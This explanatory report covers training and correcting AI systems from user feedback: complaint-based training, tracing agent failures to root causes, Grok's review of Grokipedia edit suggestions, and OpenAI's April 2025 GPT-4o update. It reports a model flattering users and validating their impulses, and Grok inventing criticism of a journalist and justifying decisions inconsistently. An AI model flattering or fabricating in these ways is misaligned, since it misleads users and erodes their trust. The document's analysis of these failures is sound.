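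Users often want opposite things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues estimated that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. So they had a model summarise each person's preferences from earlier conversations, and included the summary with the question during training. This lets the model being trained learn that a particular user wants short answers without learning to shorten everyone's.

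They then compared training on informed answers with training on fresh ones, as Liu and colleagues had done. An AI judge that had read each user's earlier conversations estimated which answers that person would prefer. The model trained on informed answers beat ChatGPT's original replies 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the model trained on fresh answers. On AlpacaEval, a general test that isn't tailored to individual users, the two models scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%.

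Complaints may therefore be most valuable for serving the people who make them, but they still need careful selection. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality examples and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer. Training on complaints improved results for individual users by 23.4 points with this filtering and by 2.5 points without it.

### Training directly on the follow-up message

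All these methods need a model to write a new answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip that step and use the follow-up message to mark which parts of the old answer were good or bad. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The researchers give the same model the request again, with the user's reply added as a hint. The model does not write anything new. It only recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the old answer.
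3. For each token, they compute

   signal = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it).

4. They update the model's weights so that tokens with a positive signal become more likely when it sees the request without the hint, and tokens with a negative signal become less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the probability of a comma after it from 0.8 to 0.1. The signal is then about +0.15 for "YES" and −2.08 for the comma. Training therefore keeps the answer and discourages the explanation, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply.

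An unrelated follow-up has little effect. If the user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks "What is 27*4?", the second question barely changes the probability the model assigns to each token of the email, so the signal is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this in a small set of illustrative examples, though the signal was occasionally slightly positive, as if changing the subject implied mild approval. A polite reply to a bad answer could cause a more serious error.

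The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on difficult mathematics and programming questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the instruction score still rose, to 84.5, but the mathematics and programming score fell to 13.4. Irrelevant messages may do little harm individually, but selecting conversations that contained feedback gave better results.

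The method also depends on how well the model understands the complaint. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved considerably on a general test of answer quality but got slightly worse at mathematics and programming. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a related method in which a model looks back over a task and writes itself hints. About a third of those hints were wrong or empty.

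The method also does not separate personal wishes from general faults. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, training discourages words such as "Hey" in later emails. This is useful if the model serves only that user. In tests with simulated users, Qwen3-4B learned a preferred style within about 50 exchanges and reversed it when the user's preference changed. In a shared model, training on one user's preference would affect everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish a sincere complaint from an attempt to make the model behave badly.

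Learning from a follow-up is harder when the model has taken many steps since the user last spoke. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service models with simulated users. In addition to the usual reward for completing the whole task, they gave the steps before each reply a small reward or penalty based on the user's reaction. The average success rate of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 34.7% to 40.6%, with most of the improvement in telecom support. The gain disappeared when the researchers randomised the reactions or shifted them by one turn, which is good evidence that the model was learning from what the users meant. But the simulated users also labelled their own reactions, for example as a confirmation or a challenge, which real customers do not do.

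## Tracing a complaint to the step that caused it

The customer-service models in the last experiment were agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as searching files, using other software and writing to the user. A complaint about an agent is usually about the last thing it did, but the cause may be many steps earlier.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has to book a hotel for a business meeting. At step 3, it reads an email from a British colleague that gives the date as 04/07. The colleague means July 4, but the assistant reads it as April 7. In steps 4 to 8, it compares hotels and prices for April. At step 9, it books a room for April 7, and at step 10, the user complains that the meeting is in July.

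A developer who looked only at step 9 might add a rule requiring the assistant to compare each booking with its plan before paying. This booking would pass the check, because the plan also has April 7. Moving the booking to July would help this user, but the assistant could misread the next date in the same way and put a reminder in the wrong month. To remove the fault, the developer has to change how the assistant reads dates at step 3, for instance by having it ask when a date is ambiguous.

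Real cases can be much longer. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failed agent runs and had people mark where each one first went wrong. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later steps corrected a different mistake in the budget but kept the wrong hotel price. Across all the runs, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. People also find this hard. Two annotators examining the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but some of the answers used to score automatic methods are probably still debatable.

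### How SIRCA works backwards from a complaint

In *SIRCA* (2026), Jiang, Lin and colleagues at Huawei describe a method that uses the complaint to narrow the search. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the agent's log into numbered steps. These include the agent's reasoning, its replies, the user's messages, and each use of a tool together with the result.
2. A language model picks out up to five user messages that point out errors. For each, it notes what was wrong, what the user expected and where the error appeared. The program discards any complaint that the model cannot support with a quotation from the log.
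3. The program looks for suspects among the agent's steps before the complaint. It favours steps that share words or numbers with the complaint, or files and tools with the step where the error appeared. A model then adds relevant steps that this matching missed.
4. A model gives each suspect a role. The step may have introduced the error, passed it on, or shown it to the user. It may also be irrelevant, or contain a mistake that the agent later corrected. The model can also suggest that the fault was something the agent failed to do.
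5. The program links each step to later steps that used its output, and estimates how strongly each suspect is connected to the complaint.
6. A model proposes repairs, and the program estimates their effect.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the roles with an agent that assumes at step 5, without checking, that a network setting is 40. It reuses the number at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20, and the user objects that the configuration file has 42. Step 5 is the origin of the error, step 12 passes it on, and step 20 shows it to the user.

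To separate an origin from its consequences, a model scores how far each step introduced the error and how far it inherited the error from earlier steps. Leaving out some adjustments, the program then computes

responsibility = introduced × (1 − inherited) × connection to the complaint.

With invented scores for the hotel example, step 3 (the misread date) might get 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.49, and step 9 (the booking) might get 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.04. The booking is more closely connected to the complaint, but the misread date contributed far more to it.

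The repairs in the last stage are static interventions, which SIRCA evaluates without running the agent again. A model suggests up to four repairs, such as reading the date as July 4, and estimates how fully each would resolve the complaint. SIRCA then deletes the affected steps from its network of links and calculates how much of the suspects' total connection to the complaint disappears. A repair, or a combination of up to three, qualifies if it removes at least 80% of that connection and scores at least 0.65 for resolving the complaint.

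This calculation can favour consequences over causes. If steps 3 and 9 are the only suspects, their total connection is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Deleting step 3 removes only 40% of that, which is too little to qualify, but deleting step 9 removes all of it, because the misread date (step 3) led to the complaint only through the booking (step 9). Among qualifying repairs, SIRCA gives priority to those that cover more of the leading suspects, so it would probably name both steps.

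### How often SIRCA finds the cause

Jiang and colleagues first tested SIRCA on 184 failed runs, each with one marked error, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They compared it with three simpler methods from the same paper. One gives a model the whole log at once, another has it read forward step by step until it finds the error, and the third repeatedly halves the part of the log left to search. A fourth method, CHIEF, builds a graph of causes.

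On the 126 shorter runs, SIRCA found the exact step 44% of the time, compared with about 33% for CHIEF, the next best. When answers one step away also counted as correct, SIRCA's lead over the best alternative shrank to about three percentage points. On the 58 longer runs, its exact accuracy ranged from 22% to 31% depending on the language model it used, and models that are stronger in general did not reliably do better.

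These runs contained no user complaints, so SIRCA wrote a substitute complaint from information about the failure. SIRCA also had the correct answer to each task, which a developer investigating a real complaint may lack. A second test, on 50 logs from telecommunications work, included complaints, and a run could have several root causes. In that test, the strongest alternative to SIRCA was giving a model the whole log at once.

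| Average result on the 50 telecom logs | SIRCA | Whole log at once |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one root cause found | 47% | 42% |
| Share of root causes found | 36% | 27% |
| Share of named steps that were root causes | 20% | 23% |

SIRCA found more of the causes, but about four in five of the steps it named were wrong. Jiang and colleagues attribute these errors to lenient rules for keeping suspected steps. They did not run SIRCA on the same logs with the complaints removed, so the results do not show how much the complaints helped.

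### Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to any diagnosis based only on a finished log. A reader can see that a step came before a failure but cannot tell whether the failure would have happened anyway. They propose restoring the agent to a saved point, changing only the suspected part of its history and letting it continue. In the hotel example, a developer would replace April 7 with July 4 after step 3 and see which date the agent booked.

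*DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause by changing the agent's instructions or plan and rerunning the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model redo a step and measures how the range of outcomes changes.

However, reruns can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test system in which tools failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved copies had left out the system's position in its random number sequence, and all 24 runs matched once the researchers restored it. An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which used 536 failed runs, reruns guided by feedback did no better than plain reruns with the same number of attempts. A developer therefore needs to compare the repaired agent with unrepaired reruns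 before attributing a success to the diagnosis.

The best repair can also depend on the model that will carry it out. In *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), Liao and Liang changed single actions in failed runs, then reran them repeatedly to measure how much each change helped. For a small model doing simulated household tasks, repairs chosen using its own reruns raised the success rate by 25 percentage points more than repairs chosen using a larger model's reruns. Repairs chosen by an AI judge that only read the log did even worse, falling 53 points short of those chosen using the small model's reruns in 30 runs selected because a single change could help. This was partly because the log did not show what was inside closed containers.

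These results favour reruns with the agent's own model where practical. But rerunning the hotel task on the live booking site could reserve a second room, and building a safe copy of the site takes work. SIRCA's cheaper method could give a developer a shortlist of suspect steps to test.

### From the faulty step to a proposed edit

A developer who knows that the error began at step 3 still has to work out what to change. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), cited by Jiang and colleagues, describes an Amazon system that looks for the faulty text behind the step and proposes an edit. The text may be in a prompt, reference document, written procedure or tool description.

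TRACE first looks for signs of dissatisfaction, including thumbs-down clicks, corrections, repeated questions and abandoned conversations. A language model then describes how the agent's actions differed from what the user expected, and reads the log backwards, looking for the earliest step whose output contains the error but whose input does not. A second model opens the suspected file, compares it with more authoritative sources and recommends creating, updating or deleting text, or doing nothing. A person reviews the recommendation.

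In the paper's main example, an assistant checks a $45,000 consulting invoice. Its written procedure requires extra review only above $50,000, but a newer company policy has lowered the limit to $25,000. Every tool works, and the assistant approves the invoice for the usual process. It ignores a database entry showing that the purchasing department has not yet approved the work, because the procedure doesn't require that check. After an audit, the user complains. TRACE identifies the outdated procedure as the cause and the ignored entry as a consequence, then finds the new policy and proposes updating the limit.

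In tests on 60 artificial conversations with planted faults, TRACE identified the right step in 73% of them, but it did so in only 40% of a set of ten long cases. It recommended the right kind of edit in 96% of the 60 conversations and the right file in 82%. Opening the files helped most with faults in reference documents, where the right edit depends on whether information is missing or out of date. For these faults, it raised the share of correct edit types from 33% to 83%.

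Zhao and colleagues call the 82% "fix effectiveness", but they did not apply the edits and run the assistant again. Every complaint in the test was also about an actual fault, whereas real users sometimes complain about correct answers.

### Matching the correction to the cause

The same complaint about the hotel could have several causes, each needing a different correction.

| Where the fault began | Possible cause in the hotel example | Suitable correction |
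|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt does not explain how to read ambiguous dates | Edit the prompt |
| Retrieved document | An old event page gives the wrong date | Update the page; if the right page exists but the search missed it, fix the search |
| Tool | The calendar software swaps the day and month | Repair the software, or its description if the model was misusing it |
| Model | The date and instructions are clear, but the model misreads them | Add an automatic check or training examples, or use another model |
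| User's request | The user typed the wrong month | Change this booking; consider having the assistant confirm dates |

TRACE's test covered only faults of the first three kinds. A developer can tell a prompt fault from a model fault by repeating step 3 several times with both the old prompt and a clearer one. If the clearer prompt stops the misreading, the model doesn't need retraining. If the user made the mistake, training on the complaint could make the model treat correct dates as wrong.

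### What Google learned from feedback on its diagnoses

*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, a tool Google has deployed to examine failed integration tests, which check whether separate parts of a program work together. A typical failure leaves 16 log files with about 2,800 lines in total. A Gemini model reads them and posts a probable cause, with links to the relevant lines, on the page where programmers review each other's code. Google collects feedback on these conclusions.

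After 224,782 runs of the tool, Google had 517 pieces of feedback from 437 developers.

| Button | Who clicks it | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Please fix | A reviewer asking the code's author to act on the diagnosis | 436 |
| Helpful | The code's author | 51 |
| Not helpful | The code's author | 30 |

Google reports that 5.8% of the feedback was "Not helpful", below the 10% limit it generally sets for tools that post on these pages. But "Please fix" is mainly a request to a colleague, and a reviewer can click it without checking the diagnosis. Of the 81 ratings from authors, 37% were negative.

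Three experts judged 64 of 71 randomly chosen diagnoses (90%) successful. Ziftci and colleagues suggest that the authors' ratings were lower because people are more likely to report bad experiences. The experts' standard was also lenient, since a diagnosis could pass if any log line it highlighted gave accurate context for the cause.

The paper does not break down the reasons for the 30 negative reports, but the team investigated the experts' seven failed cases and interviewed 11 developers. In all seven cases, the testing system had failed to save important logs when a program crashed. One interviewee complained about a message from Auto-Diagnose asking for more information, one of about 20 such messages, and the team traced it to the same kind of fault. The prompt instructs the model not to guess when logs are missing, so the right fix was to repair the log storage. Prompting the model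 to sound more certain might have pleased users but hidden the fault.

The team also concluded that developers are especially sensitive to unhelpful diagnoses they didn't ask for. A wrong diagnosis can also mislead them. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues had six practitioners at Westermo, a maker of network equipment, assess AI reports on two test failures. The practitioners warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. If a report called something normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there." They valued the log excerpts even when they rejected the proposed cause.

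## Grokipedia: user corrections reviewed by an AI

Amazon's TRACE proposes edits but leaves the final decision to a person. Elon Musk's company xAI let a model decide on the corrections that readers suggested to Grokipedia, its online encyclopedia. Musk launched the site in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors he considers biased. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles, often starting from Wikipedia's text. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), 56% of the Grokipedia articles in its sample came largely from English Wikipedia. The site had about 885,000 articles at launch and over six million by August 2026.

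### How a suggestion becomes an edit

At first, readers could not suggest any changes. Hart (2025), in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a report for The Verge, described the system that xAI introduced a few weeks later. It works as follows:

1. A reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and describes the change. The reader can also supply new wording and sources.
2. The suggestion joins a queue, where its status is "in review".
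3. Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected" and writes an explanation.
4. Once Grok has made an approved change to the article, the status becomes "implemented".

Each article has a public log of users' suggestions and the AI's decisions. A suggestion is far more informative than a thumbs-down because it identifies the faulty passage and often includes a replacement and evidence. However, the correction changes only the article, not the model that made the mistake.

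### What Grok accepted, and from whom

Two groups of researchers have analysed Grok's decisions using different data. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected edits from a live feed on the site between October 2025 and January 2026. The median time to a decision was about three minutes. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok accepted 70% of the suggestions that people made.

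DiResta and Robertson (2026) published the later analysis, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, in Lawfare. They typed 10,000 common title words into the site's search box and collected the popular pages it suggested. Of the about 300,000 pages they collected, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, and these had 225,496 suggestions in total. Before decisions stopped in April 2026, Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of the suggestions tagged as factual updates.

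The two percentages cover different sets of suggestions, so they do not show that Grok became more lenient. The Tow Center's 70% covers only suggestions from people, while the Lawfare figure covers one category of edit on popular pages and seems to include Grok's own suggestions. Neither percentage measures how many of Grok's decisions were right. Only a check like the one Meta paid crowdworkers to do on a sample of BlenderBot 3's flags could show that.

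In the Lawfare data, 13 people made 42.6% of all human requests, or about 40,000, while more than half of the contributors suggested only one edit. The most active contributor submitted over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. Such committed volunteers can improve an encyclopedia considerably, but they also decide which subjects get attention. If xAI had used the number of requests to judge what readers wanted fixed, those 13 people would have had about three-quarters as much influence as all the other contributors combined.

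Grok also submits suggestions to itself. Its submissions jumped in December 2025, overtook those from people around January and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total in the Tow Center's data. Many seem to come from trending topics and daily news on X, Musk's social network. In the Lawfare data, which covers a longer period, two automated accounts called "grok" and "Grok Editor" made 57.8% of all requests.

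CJR reports that Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the rate for suggestions from people. For example, it suggested adding to the article on Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict.

That decision was about relevance, which a model can judge from the text in front of it. A factual error that the model has just made is harder for it to catch. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of new files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. A reviewer that lacks the same information is unlikely to catch such a mistake unless it searches for newer evidence. The AI judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment on repaired answers had a similar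 weakness.

The reviewer therefore needs some independence from the system that made the error. xAI could have a different model review the suggestions, ideally one from another developer, and require it to search for sources before deciding. Two models trained on much the same text may still make some of the same mistakes, so a person would have to check a sample of their decisions.

### Persuading the reviewer

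Hart found that Grok could reach opposite decisions on similar requests. A reader asked Grok to verify a statement in the article about Musk, in which he linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates. Grok rejected the request as unnecessary, then accepted a similar request with different wording and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. Readers also disagreed about how the article should name Musk's transgender daughter and which pronouns it should use for her. Grok handled their requests one at a time, which left a mixture of both versions in the text.

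These examples show that Grok was inconsistent, but not how often. Grok also rejected false claims in some important cases. Hart found that it had turned down repeated requests to say that far fewer people died in the Holocaust than actually did.

In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, New York Times reporter Charlie Savage (2026) described a more detailed test. Grokipedia's article about him contained criticism that nobody had made, based on articles that did not exist. He listed the errors in a blog post, and a reader using the name Virginia Belmont offered to show the post to Grok. Belmont, an experienced Wikipedia editor, had already suggested over 100 edits to Grokipedia.

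Belmont first asked Grok to read the blog post, confirm that it was accurate and make any necessary corrections. Grok refused, explaining that the request was too vague and that the post was self-published by someone with a possible motive to remove criticism.

This policy was reasonable, but it left Savage with a difficult problem, because there is usually no independent source stating that an imaginary article was never published. An error such as the wrong date for a battle is easier to correct, since a reader can cite a book with the right one.

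Savage got around this for one of the false claims. According to Grokipedia, a National Review writer had accused him on August 4, 2020 of selectively quoting a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement in a July 30 article, but the agreement did not exist until August 19. Belmont submitted a new request about this claim alone, with the blog post and a Justice Department press release, and Grok deleted the claim.

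The second request was narrower and had better evidence, so the different result does not by itself show that Grok was inconsistent. Its explanations are more troubling because they seem tailored to each decision. Grok first treated the blog post as less reliable because Savage wrote it, then called the same post reliable because it "originates from the subject of the article". Independent evidence can make a biased source more believable, but the bias is still not a reason to trust it.

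The reviewer's stated reasons were still useful here, because Savage learned from them what to change in the second request and outsiders could see the contradiction. But a fluent explanation does not show that the reviewer applied a consistent rule. xAI would need to test that separately, for example by submitting the same request in several wordings and counting how often the decision changed.

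Savage then submitted requests himself and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. He believed Grok had invented the criticism because it was trying too hard to present a conservative view of him. If he was right, the cause was how xAI had set Grok up to write, and deleting the claims did nothing to stop it from inventing others.

Grok had also required more evidence to remove the claims than to publish them. A better rule would be for the reviewer to look for the source of any disputed claim and delete the claim if there is none. Under that rule, Savage would not have needed to prove a negative.

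### How the log and the queue broke down

Grokipedia's review system failed in stages during the first months of 2026. The dates below come from DiResta and Robertson's analysis and figures in PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-January to early March | The live feed of edits stopped working |
| March 14 | A rewrite of articles across the site changed the status of earlier suggestions |
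| March 22 | Grok made its last approved changes to articles |
| March to mid-April | Grok stopped submitting its own suggestions, in stages |
| April 24–25 | Grok made its last decisions |

The March 14 rewrite damaged the log because each suggestion was tied to the words that the reader had highlighted. Once those words changed, the software could not find the passage and relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". In the Tow Center's records, for example, Grok had approved ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The site later showed nine of them as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes.

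The relabelling misled contributors about what had happened to their work. Acceptance rates calculated from the current log may also be too low, possibly including the 76.5% in the Lawfare data. A reliable log would keep the original decision and a copy of the old passage, and record any later change as a separate entry. DiResta and Robertson could detect the relabelling only because the Tow Center had saved its own copy.

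After April 24, readers could still submit suggestions, but Grok no longer decided on them. DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether it was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted a plain fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time. Other readers had suggested the same update, some the day after the June 12 sale, and all the requests remained in review. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text.

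By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision, and another 8,658 had been approved but never added to the articles. Since April, people had submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week, or only about 3,000 in total. If these figures cover the same pages, most of the unanswered suggestions were submitted before the halt. Grok's median decision time of three minutes may therefore have left out many suggestions that never got an answer.

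DiResta and Robertson argue that spam did not cause the halt, because 97% of the submissions were tagged as factual updates. The tag is weak evidence, since someone can label a false claim as a factual update. The order of events is more convincing, because Grok's own suggestions stopped before its decisions did, which points to a change inside xAI. The company did not announce the halt, and according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, it did not respond to The Verge.

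In the Lawfare interview *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta called the lack of an announcement the bigger problem. A notice would have told contributors not to waste their time and warned readers that the articles were out of date. Other AI systems were also using the site as a source. By March, the analytics company Ahrefs had counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several of them, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. This was far fewer than Wikipedia's 25 million, but enough to spread old errors to people who had never visited Grokipedia.

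### Reviewing resumes

Grok started reviewing suggestions again in late September 2026. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news article from September 30, reported that Grok had begun to process readers' suggestions. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that the site now listed people who had died since April as dead, but less prominent pages still had many errors. It is unclear whether Grok has dealt with the old suggestions.

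The articles still needed many corrections in November. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about himself, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A second article mixed up his life with that of a baseball player with the same name. Reader suggestions can correct such errors only if someone who knows the facts notices and reports them, which is much less likely for an obscure person than for Musk.

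### How Wikipedia reviews changes

On Wikipedia, most edits appear immediately, and other volunteers check them afterwards. They can see who made each change, compare it with the previous version and undo it. Editors discuss disagreements on a public page attached to the article. 404 Media's *Grokipedia is the antithesis of everything that makes Wikipedia good* (2025) describes a debate over which deaths belong on a list of unusual deaths. One editor objected to including people killed by hippos, because hippos are dangerous and such deaths are not unusual.

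Wikipedia's volunteer administrators can block people who misuse the site or restrict who may edit a page. Hart found that Wikipedia had restricted editing of its pages on Hitler and the Second World War and publicly explained why, while Grokipedia's equivalents were open to repeated false suggestions.

Appeals are also easier on Wikipedia. An editor who loses an argument can bring in other people, who may know more about the subject or have no stake in it. Savage and Belmont could only rewrite their request and submit it to Grok again. Such a system favours people with the time and skill to find wording that Grok accepts, whether or not they are right.

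Wikipedia publishes edits before anyone has checked them, so readers can see false information until a volunteer removes it. The process also takes a lot of human effort, with volunteers making about 250,000 edits a day, and Adair describes the editors as overworked. His own Wikipedia article had no errors, but he thought it gave too much space to trivial events, left out criticism and neglected more important parts of his career. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy prevented him from improving it himself.

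### When fast automated review makes sense

A model can review suggestions in volumes that would be expensive for paid staff to handle. People made about 95,000 of the suggestions in the Lawfare data. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one full-time employee about 8,000 hours, or nearly four years. Human review would also delay corrections for someone like Savage, who had a strong interest in getting false claims about himself removed quickly.

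Neither DiResta nor Adair objects to AI helping with an encyclopedia. DiResta described her Grokipedia biography as "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane", and said that the good part was much deeper than anything Wikipedia would publish. Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find missing details and add balance.

Speed is most valuable where a mistake is easy to check and undo. A model could safely approve the SpaceX update after finding it in two independent news sources, because another reader could quickly reverse the change if it was wrong. The model could also reject obvious vandalism and set aside duplicates so people did not have to read the same request many times.

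When a disputed claim is about a living person, a wrong decision can damage their reputation, and the evidence is often incomplete. The model could still collect sources and remove claims that have none, but a human reviewer should decide the rest and hear any appeals. If suggestions arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the site should show the expected wait and mark the passage as disputed until someone reviews it. Grokipedia's readers had no such warning during the five months when Grok made no decisions.

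## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs ratings and a model that flattered

Readers' suggestions to Grokipedia changed only its articles, but OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to train the model itself. For an update released in April 2025, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at a time when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes one user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to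 OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. This reduced the flattery quickly, but a prompt affects a model's behaviour less than training does. On Monday, the company began returning everyone to an earlier version. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would probably get it later that day.

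### What OpenAI thought had gone wrong

OpenAI develops an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the age of its training data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new signal from thumbs ratings probably made this worse. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

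OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's Joanne Jang, who similarly admitted that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. These accounts make it likely that the ratings mattered a great deal.

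It is also unclear how OpenAI had used thumbs ratings before. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, presents them as a normal part of teaching its models. The longer post of May 2 describes the thumbs reward as an addition in the April update. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both posts could be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings another way, such as to select training examples, but neither explains this.

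The company was certainly training on another form of user approval, the choices people made when ChatGPT showed them two answers and asked which they preferred. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) trace much of GPT-4o's popularity to these choices, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on them showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the choices in later updates. Schechner and colleagues add that some employees had warned that overusing this data could make the model unsafe.

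The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A paid annotator may be more willing to reward criticism of a business plan than a user asking about their own plan, because the annotator has no stake in the verdict.

Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or was too eager to validate people who asked for advice. Before training on preferences between answers, when the models had learned only from general text and example replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of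 nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

ChatGPT might therefore have flattered users to some extent without any ratings, but something in the April update must have caused the sudden increase. The new reward signal is a strong candidate for the cause. Another possible cause is the set of example replies that OpenAI trains on before it applies the reward signals.

### How a new reward can make flattery win

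Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model produces a candid answer and a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal, based on user ratings, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. These scores are invented. If the developer multiplies the user score by a weight w and adds it to the main score, the totals are:

| Answer | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
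|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: 0.8 + 0.4w | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

Flattery wins when

0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.4w,

which simplifies to 0.5w > 0.2, or w > 0.4. Below that weight, training makes the candid answer more likely. Above it, training makes the flattering answer more likely, although the main signal still prefers candour.

The threshold is the candid answer's lead on the main signal (0.2) divided by the flattering answer's lead with users (0.5). If the candid answer led by only 0.05 on the main signal, the flattering answer would win at any weight above 0.1. Flattery is therefore most likely to spread on questions where good and bad answers score almost the same on the main signal. Personal advice is probably one such area, because it rarely has a single correct answer that a developer can check.

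The same arithmetic shows how two changes can each pass a test and still fail together. If the developer only adds user ratings, with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.92 to 0.87. If the developer only makes other changes that reduce the main signal's weight from 1 to 0.7, the candid answer wins by 0.56 to 0.42. With both changes, the flattering answer wins, because it scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 and the candid one scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

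This matches OpenAI's description of changes that looked good separately. It is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the weights it used. Meta has published the weights it used for one of its own chatbots.

### Why the checks before launch failed

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline tests, in which a model answers fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not yet made its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, part of the launch process.

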